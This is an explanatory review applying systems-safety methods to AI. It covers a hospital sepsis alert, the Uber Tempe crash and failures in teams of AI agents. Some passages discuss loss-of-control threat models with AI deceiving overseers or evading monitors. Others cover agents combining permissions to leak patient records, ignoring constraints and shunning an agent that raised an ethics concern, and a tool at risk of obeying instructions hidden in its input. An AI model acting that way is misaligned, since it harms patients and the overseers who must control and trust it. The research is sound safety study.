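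These are possible routes to harm, and the researchers did not find that the city had wrongly refused anyone benefits. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the maps. One of them said their work was about "the human interest", which a map of a system does not capture. The criticism is fair because the analysis can show where a complaint gets stuck but not what the delay means to someone who cannot pay the rent.

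### Loss of control over AI

STAMP treats every accident as a loss of control, so it naturally applies to the fear that people will lose control of AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take the simplest case, in which people direct a process that contains an AI, and list possible causes of this loss that analysts can use as prompts. They expect two of the four kinds of unsafe action, wrong timing and wrong duration, to be especially hard to prevent, because an AI can act much faster than the people in charge of it.

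Barrett and colleagues note that STPA has already been applied to systems in which a weaker intelligence directs a stronger one, as when a chief executive runs an organisation of thousands. They also point out that the comparison has limits, because an AI may be far faster than people and able to deceive them on a much larger scale. Whether the method would work for a superintelligence is, in their view, an open question. If no control structure could contain such a system, they suggest, trying to draw one might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

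*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to current practice, an AI company whose agents write code for its own systems. The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers decided against FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual parts, and instead combined STPA with two related methods.

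The first of these, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, looks for gaps in a plan before anyone builds the system. Carlucci and colleagues used companies' published safety frameworks as the plan. They found a named controller with authority to expand a model's use, but none with authority to cut it back. Such a controller may exist inside the companies, but outsiders cannot check whether one does.

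STPA then showed how a correct decision could come too late. If a warning sat in a queue or approval was slow, a safety team might order an agent to stop after the agent had already done damage.

Analysts use the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm when no single control has failed. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete monitoring rules that had never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision would be reasonable, but together they would leave every safeguard weaker. The company might then switch to a new model while its monitors were still set for the old one, much as the hospital might keep its old threshold after the vendor's update.

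Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they cannot say whether any company has these problems. The third method also assumes that everyone is trying to do their job well, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

### A language model as the analyst

Working through every control action is tedious, so researchers have begun using language models for it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a blank entry for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in every entry or explain why the entry does not apply.

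Five language models released in 2024 and 2025 analysed a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o listed the fewest unsafe actions, an average of 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most, an average of 183. Longer lists are not necessarily better, and no safety engineers checked the lists independently.

Tetteh and colleagues then ran an STPA on the tool itself. The hazards included sending out a report that still contained errors and obeying instructions hidden in a system description. From such hazards they derived eight rules, including logging every call to the model and blocking a report until its errors are fixed. When the tool analysed a description of itself, a strong pair of models produced all eight rules and a weaker pair produced three. A program counted the rules by searching for key phrases, so the counts reflect which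 subjects appeared in the output, not the quality of the reasoning.

A separate set of 21 instructions, including one not to invent safety standards, had a clearer effect. It raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. An early run had also suggested that the fullest instructions made the tool identify more of its own hazards, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. They wrote both the rules and the scoring criteria, and they say the most important evidence still missing is a comparison with human experts.

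### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

Critics of STPA call it laborious. A system of ten controllers with five control actions each gives analysts 200 questions to answer before they start looking for causes. Mylius replies that a team can begin with the loss it fears most and reuse much of the work later. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That result was worth the effort, although the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns service failures, not injuries.

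The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the hospital's control structure, one analyst might treat the alert as an instruction to the nurse, while another might treat it as information the nurse uses. Carlucci and colleagues reply that the method leaves a written record of such choices, which others can challenge. This makes omissions easier to find but does not guarantee that anyone finds them. A better remedy is to include people with different backgrounds. Jatho and colleagues said their sociologist's contribution was useful in both of their case studies, and de Troya and colleagues found that each group noticed different gaps. A hospital should therefore include a night nurse in its analysis as well as the vendor's engineers.

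STPA gives no probabilities, so managers cannot use it to work out whether a second nurse or a better model would save more lives. Mylius defends this omission for frontier AI, as do Carlucci and colleagues, because there is little data and a precise figure would give false confidence. A practitioner whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed made the same point about scoring future risks: "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely." The defence is weaker for a hospital, which can count dismissed alerts and measure how long patients wait. Its analysts should use STPA to choose what to measure, then collect the data.

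The method may not find every hazard, and some questions are outside its scope. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but neither can establish whether anyone should automate that judgement.

General-purpose models are the hardest to analyse, because an analysis begins with a particular use and its losses. Several practitioners doubted that either method could work for a language or image model with no defined use. Mylius analyses one deployment at a time, while Barrett and colleagues propose shared lists of causes for common arrangements of control. Both would help a hospital that adapts a general-purpose model to detect sepsis, since the hospital knows what the model is for. The model's developer can also analyse its own decisions, such as who has the authority to withdraw a model. It cannot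 foresee every product that other companies will build, but it can improve its feedback by requiring those companies to report what they use the model for and what goes wrong.

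## Operators, managers and incentives as parts of the system

Designers who know that a model will make mistakes often rely on a person, called a human in the loop, to catch them. A hospital can tolerate an alert that is wrong four times out of five because a nurse checks the patient before anyone gives a drug. The nurse acts as a guard and, like any guard, will miss some of the component's failures. The number missed depends on the nurse's training and workload, which managers control.

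The National Academies committee observes that machine learning in medical imaging and diagnosis usually advises a practitioner, who remains responsible for the patient's safety. By contrast, developers in safety-critical engineering are generally supposed to show, before release, that the system is safe without human intervention.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Long before machine learning was common, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why human operators are weak safeguards. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

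Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become a beginner again. But operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

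Monitoring is no easier for operators, since experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator has no good basis for checking a computer's decisions if managers installed it because it makes better decisions than people do.

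A nurse who receives a sepsis alert is better placed than Bainbridge's operator because the alert identifies a particular patient, whom the nurse can examine for evidence the model may not have. For patients the model has missed, the hospital still depends on staff to keep watch without prompting, which people do badly.

People tend to check a system less carefully when it rarely fails, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University worried that people would oversee medical AI less closely as it became more accurate.

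Operators' growing trust in a model could cancel out an improvement in its accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong once in 100 cases and a doctor catches 90 per cent of its errors, so that one error in 1,000 cases reaches a patient. A new version is wrong only once in 500 cases, but the doctor has come to trust it and catches 40 per cent of its errors. Now 1.2 errors in 1,000 cases reach a patient, slightly more than before, even though the model makes a fifth as many.

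Giving operators too much work can do as much damage as giving them too little. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Automating the easy work can also make the remaining work harder. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop about a call centre that automated its simple calls. The staff lost the breaks those calls had given them, and their stress and anxiety rose.

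Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. If a failure would be unacceptable, would develop too fast for an operator to respond, and has no reliable automatic response, nobody should build the plant. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training because its operators get the least practice, which is a difficulty for managers who bought it to save money.

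### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away.

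| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
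| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked and the system reported no faults, but the problem was how the software used the sensor data. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing away from a marked crossing among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. They could have foreseen the need, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators said they routinely met people who crossed roads in this way.

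The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator received no warning during that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would only make it less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

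The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre tested a real car with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

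The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

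Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. It then combined the jobs, which let it run more cars, and supplied a tablet to make the recording easier. A camera faced each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. They had still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in the 11 months to February 2018, so Uber had reason to think the problem was not confined to one person. Uber had no safety division, and the head of operations, who ran the tests, also had the duties of a safety manager.

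Several changes might each have prevented the death. The investigators' timing suggests that an attentive operator could have done so, and the simulation and track test suggest that Volvo's brakes could have too. Uber also simulated the crash with revised software that kept an object's earlier positions, and the car braked more than four seconds before impact. This evidence is weaker because Uber was testing the software on the accident that had prompted the revision. Nobody tested whether a second operator would have helped, though having a colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

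Uber had technical reasons for the braking delay and for switching off Volvo's system. Both decisions relied on an alert operator to intervene when needed, but Uber then removed the operator's colleague from the car and hardly checked whether the operator was watching. An engineer responsible for only one of these decisions could have missed the danger. Somebody needed to consider them together, but nobody at Uber had that as their only job.

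The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

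The term fits only partly. It best describes people who had little power to prevent the accident, whereas this operator had time to stop the car and was breaking a rule she knew. But Uber had given her a task that decades of research suggested people would do badly, and it could have used its cameras to check whether she was doing it.

Human oversight remains a problem when the operator is no longer in the car, though it takes a different form. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop about a crash involving a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, in which people could oversee the vehicles but not intervene in time. She also criticised Cruise for expanding in San Francisco without enough training data on articulated buses, which bend in the middle. A Cruise car had hit one in 2023.

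### Comparisons with Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

Kroll and colleagues argue that companies developing AI are repeating mistakes that led to older disasters. In their view, these companies underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and pass difficult decisions down to operators. The argument depends on how closely AI development resembles the older cases.

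The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision, called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a fault as normal because it has not yet caused visible harm. The same could happen in a hospital where nurses dismiss hundreds of alerts and no patient dies.

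The comparison is limited because the engineers could name the part that might fail and the condition that would make it fail. A model's developers often have no equivalent of a minimum launch temperature, and no one may know which patients a sepsis model fails. Listening to the engineers would have been enough to delay the launch. A hospital has to protect staff who dissent too, but it must also pay for tests that can find the failures they would report.

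The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer match. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. After fatal accidents, airlines could not fly the aircraft for well over a year. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it accepts a vendor's results from other hospitals without testing the model on its own patients. According to Cummings, Cruise did too when it took its cars to streets with unfamiliar buses. With a learned component, important differences may be harder to find because nobody can look them up in a specification. The case for local testing is therefore even stronger for machine learning than for ordinary software.

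### Accounts from Dutch organisations

Two studies from Delft University of Technology looked for such problems in organisations that already use machine learning. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 professionals from ten Dutch public organisations, some of which used machine learning and others supervised its use. The interviewees described risks from complicated organisations, weak safety cultures, missing knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and systems too complex for anyone to understand fully.

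In one case, a citizen kept suffering from wrong decisions because the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that had issued it. This was discovered only when everyone involved met. No test of a model's accuracy on that data would have revealed the difference.

Several interviewees doubted that the civil servants who checked a model's output provided a real safeguard. One said that once a system seemed to work, an organisation might replace expensive staff with "cheap labor" to check it, and so lose the skill to do the task by hand. Bainbridge warned of the same loss of skill. Another said that staff followed the model only when they agreed with it, which strengthened their existing opinions. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, but it makes the check just as weak, because the model corrects none of people's mistakes if they accept only the outputs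 that match their own views.

Interviewees also thought that overlapping responsibilities made each person more likely to assume that someone else would notice a problem, as can happen in teams of AI agents. Some said that people stopped thinking about safety once they had a checklist to complete. Fear of blame discouraged openness, and in one case a political row over a mistake was still making it harder to develop algorithms transparently four years later.

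Delfos and colleagues then listed subjects that they had expected from system safety theory but that no interviewee had raised. These included explicit limits on what a system may do, a control structure to enforce them, and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. The omissions may be due as much to the interview questions as to what the interviewees knew. The researchers had asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, and few people mention a control structure unprompted if they have never met the term.

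In the second study, *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) asked people in finance who help build and manage models to draw the steps in their work. The resulting map covered experiments, deployment and monitoring, and concentrated on data, software and technical measures of performance. It left out the final outcomes and much of the setting in which people use the model's output. A bank following such a process would soon notice a drop in the model's accuracy, but might not notice that its staff had stopped questioning the results. Dobbe and Wolters propose guidelines for closing this gap but have not yet tested them in practice.

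### Whether organisational explanations fit any accident

Every large organisation has deadlines, budgets and people who do not talk to each other. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some of these conditions and call them causes. Investigators do not examine organisations that have the same conditions but no accident, so nobody knows how common the conditions are in those organisations.

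Some of the work described here is open to this objection. Kroll and colleagues' summary of the six mistakes uses the Chernobyl disaster to illustrate three of them, which suggests that the categories are loose. Their example of poor risk perception in AI is a model that chose patients for extra medical care. Its developers used the cost of past care to measure how ill people were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who spend less on care for the same conditions. The developers were already worried about bias but chose the wrong thing to predict, and calling this a failure of perception adds little.

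Delfos and colleagues first sorted the interviews into categories taken from the theory they were examining, and said that only observations that contradicted or failed to support the theory would count against it. But a theory that covers technology, people, rules and culture can accommodate almost anything an interviewee says. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that this theory explains accidents better than another would, though they are good evidence of what worries these officials.

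The Tempe investigation holds up better because its main claims are specific. Anyone at Uber could have pointed out before the crash that the company had removed the second operator from its cars, that supervisors seldom reviewed the footage and that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled. The NTSB's broader conclusion, that all of Uber's failings followed from an inadequate safety culture, is less informative because the evidence for the poor culture is largely those same failings, so the conclusion does little to explain them. An organisational explanation is useful when it identifies a decision that someone could have made differently and gives a reason to think the outcome would have changed.

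### Which measures have evidence behind them

Incident reporting has a long history in aviation and medicine, where some schemes protect the people who report, but it depends heavily on people's willingness to speak. Bates told the National Academies workshop that a recent study found harm in one in four hospital inpatients, and that spontaneous reporting had reduced harm less than people had hoped. Banks warned that rewarding staff for an accident-free record can encourage them to hide accidents. Uber had asked its operators to report themselves and each other, yet nobody reported the operator in Tempe. Voluntary reports are worth collecting, but a fall in their number may reflect less reporting rather than fewer incidents, so a hospital should also review a sample of cases that nobody reported.

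How well independent safety roles work appears to depend on how much power they have. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the disagreement was not sincere or the rest of the team saw it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues infer that critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. After the crash, Uber created a safety department separate from the people who developed and tested the cars, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. Both changes address faults that the investigators found. By the time of the NTSB report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, which is too little driving to show whether the new department had made the cars safer.

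Kroll and colleagues cite better results for some kinds of team training, which can substantially improve safety by helping junior staff challenge senior staff and by giving everyone a shared understanding of the situation. They find little research on whether documenting a model and its data improves safety, and they note that studies of diverse teams have measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

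To deal with incentives, Kroll and colleagues also describe a method that technology companies already use to keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance how much disruption is acceptable, and if a service exceeds that amount, its developers postpone new features. Senior managers can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The method works partly because the company itself loses money when its website is unavailable. When the harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators will often have to put pressure on the company.

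A hospital could treat its limit on waits for sepsis alerts in the same way. If managers agree before the trial to bring back the second nurse once waits exceed the limit, nobody has to argue about the budget again. The rule does not depend on vigilance or a change in culture, and the hospital can check its own records to see whether managers have followed it.

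## How safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Uber's decisions about its test car were most dangerous in combination. Groups of AI agents can fail similarly even when each agent passes its own tests.

### The smallest case

Suppose a hospital uses two agents. One can read patient records but cannot send anything outside the hospital. The other can email anyone but cannot open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if they can pass messages to each other, the first can send a record to the second, which can email it outside the hospital.

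Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces this pattern to three elements. One agent has capability u₁, the other has capability u₂, and a single rule states that u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden result, f. Spera then calculates the closure of each set of capabilities, meaning everything an agent can eventually reach from it. The calculation starts with the set, adds the result of every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears:

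Closure of {u₁} = {u₁}

Closure of {u₂} = {u₂}

Closure of {u₁, u₂} = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent alone passes a check for f, but the pair fails. In larger systems, one rule's result can trigger another rule. In Spera's travel example, a system starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds, it has twelve, including booking flights and selling insurance.

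Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known. Logicians had described it, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions. Spera has a provisional patent on the method and therefore a commercial interest in the problem.

The proof shows that separate checks can miss a danger, but it doesn't show that most combinations are dangerous. Checking the combined set would have revealed the leak, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the list of rules. Writing a complete list for a general-purpose agent is harder.

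Joint requirements are common. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6 per cent (47.4 per cent in one benchmark and 36.5 per cent in the other). But most joint requirements are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, so the figure does not measure how often agents could combine their capabilities to do harm.

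### A team that builds a sepsis classifier

A team can also fail without gaining any new capability, because nobody takes care of the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of septic patients at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

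No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so even a perfect one would leave half the septic patients untreated. The agents knew both goals and had to choose how much of each to sacrifice.

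In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each of eight coders, who could not message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model. The safety score was the share of septic patients that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team scored about 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

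Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, as the Dutch officials feared their colleagues would. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

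This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers did not control which agents tested the program, so another factor may have affected both the testing and the score. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's final score, which could have influenced its entries, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes how the problem arises. In the study, agents with narrow tasks tended to ignore any constraint missing from their own instructions. When an agent did raise an ethical concern by email, others ignored it and then stopped writing to that agent.

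### Why a safety lead helped more than reviewers

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. The table gives the change in safety score, in points, compared with the original team.

| Model | Single agent instead | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +54 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +16 | +29 |
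| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 | +7 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +11 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 | +5 | +19 |

Shen and colleagues also tried having dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager approve each part. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably because each reviewer still approved one part, while the failure appeared only when all the parts ran together. The researchers saw reviewers run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. One reviewer had written a balanced news recommender, yet approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

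Agents could raise problems in the group chat, but no one was required to look for them. The chat helped a great deal with Mythos Preview but not at all with Opus 4.6. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not work reliably either.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for making sure the finished program was safe and allowed to change anybody's code. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, to set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document did not make agents test more often, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. The two measures therefore address different weaknesses, which may be why combining them was the most reliable approach. With both in place, the Opus 4.7 team was still about seven points below the single agent.

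The safety score ignores false alarms, so a higher score is not always better. A program that treated every patient would score 100 but use four times the budget. With Mythos Preview, the lead and document together added 84 points, so the original team must have caught at most about 16 per cent of septic patients. The single agent scored 59 points higher than the original team, so it caught at most about 75 per cent and missed at least a quarter. The comparison therefore shows that the team did worse than a single agent, but it does not show that a single agent would be safe enough.

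Diffusion of responsibility explains less of the gap in the second software task. Agents had to build a program that picked 50 news articles from a set of 45 true and 45 false ones. The goals were to include at most 5 per cent misinformation and to attract at least 5 million views. Any full list had to contain at least 10 per cent misinformation, and the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 16 per cent of the average gap, compared with 84 per cent in the sepsis task. The lead and document still brought every team except Opus 4.6's to within a few points of the single agent.

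In the third set of tasks, teams wrote business proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted something unethical, such as a way around sanctions. A language model scored the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse than a single agent, and teams on Opus 4.7 sometimes did too. The gaps were smaller for the other models. The Opus 4.1 team scored higher than the single agent when an independent ethics lead had authority over the team.

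Both software tasks require a choice between safety and another goal, so they do not show how often teams fail when the goals are compatible. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Shen and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models and found no general gap, but one of them, GPT-4.1, already scored poorly on ethics when it worked alone.

Results vary widely even within one company's models. Shen and colleagues found that the sepsis gap almost disappeared with Opus 4.5. The later study, which used a different team of agents, measured a 35-point gap with Opus 4.6. Deployers therefore have to test each team they use, because neither a single agent's score nor the results of a team built on an earlier model are a reliable guide.

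### Agents that share resources

The agents in those teams all worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each served a different person and had to share something, such as a budget or a calendar. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios using up to five models from three developers.

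In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent. Agents in larger teams were less active, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The gap was smaller when four coding agents shared a queue for adding changes to a program, at 81 per cent against 92 with Opus 5.

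In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook anyone they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded for 93 per cent of patients as a coordinator but only 57 per cent as a team. In 80 per cent of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was not always the cause.

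Clearer instructions, including a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. This suggests that unclear instructions caused many of the team's earlier failures. It does not show that teams are better, because the coordinator had reached 84.3 per cent without the clearer instructions.

The right fix depends on why the agents failed. When agents placed group orders for food or travel, one user's special request almost always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, and 46 per cent succeeded with no change. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference, with 47 per cent succeeding, because the lead could still miss the message. Blocking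 the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent. A lead agent had been more useful for sharing a computing budget, where the problem was that nobody set priorities.

Most of these failures wasted resources or disappointed users without injuring anyone, although a real clinic that missed urgent patients could harm them. A coordinator also has to see everyone's requests, which patients or rival companies may not allow.

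Agents can also get in each other's way by reacting alike. In a traffic experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the less crowded road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of shared information by giving nine agents either the same random number or different ones before they chose between services. With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, but groups given different numbers used the available capacity much better. A test that measured only how often individual agents chose each service would have missed this difference.

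### When separate checks are enough

Engineers could hardly build a large system if they had to test every combination of its parts. They can avoid this by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each part, which sets out what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to the actions an agent takes through software. If A is the set of behaviours that fit the assumptions and G is the set that fit the guarantees, a part satisfies its contract when:

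Every possible behaviour of the part is in G or outside A

A contract's guarantees apply only when its assumptions are true. Engineers therefore check each part against its own contract, and then check that the other parts or the surroundings satisfy all of that contract's assumptions.

The hospital's contracts might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | The laboratory sends each result within an hour | The model never receives an older result without a warning |
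| Machine learning component | Results are recent, and patients resemble those in the tests | At most five alerts an hour |
| Nurse | At most four alerts an hour, each taking 15 minutes | Every alert gets a check |

A system can fail even when every part meets its contract. For example, a component's contract might allow it to produce five alerts an hour when the nurse can handle only four. Comparing the contracts reveals this mismatch before any patient is at risk.

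The same comparison would reveal the problem with Spera's pair. The agent that reads records is safe only if no recipient of its output can send it outside the hospital, and the agent that sends emails does not guarantee this. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes conditions for passing work safely between agents. For example, an agent must not gain authority from a handover unless someone grants it separately, and each permission must specify the exact action, its destination and the type of data. A permission that allowed only appointment reminders to leave the hospital would not cover patient records.

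*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient when information changes meaning as it passes between parts, as it did for the Dutch citizen whose data two organisations interpreted differently.

We can rarely be certain that a learned component will satisfy its contract, so *ScenicProver* (2025) uses the probability that it will. The chance that at least one part breaks its contract is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the failures are related. If four parts each fail 1 per cent of the time, all four will therefore work at least 96 per cent of the time. If each fails 25 per cent of the time, the same calculation guarantees nothing. For one four-stage system of agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised the guaranteed success rate from 25 to 41 per cent by adding measurements of how the agents'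 results coincided, but that is still far too low for a hospital.

Some goals are also hard to divide into contracts. To split "catch 95 per cent of septic patients" among eight coders, the manager would have to know how an error in each part affected the final decision. Without that knowledge, all eight could deliver what the manager asked for and the program could still miss most of the patients, so somebody had to run it on real data and count how many it caught.

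## Showing that the whole system is safe enough

Before a hospital switches on a sepsis alert, somebody has to decide whether the program catches enough septic patients, given what staff know about the nurses, the software and the managers' plans. Engineers in many industries make such decisions with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Engineers now write safety cases for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings too.

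### Claims, arguments and evidence

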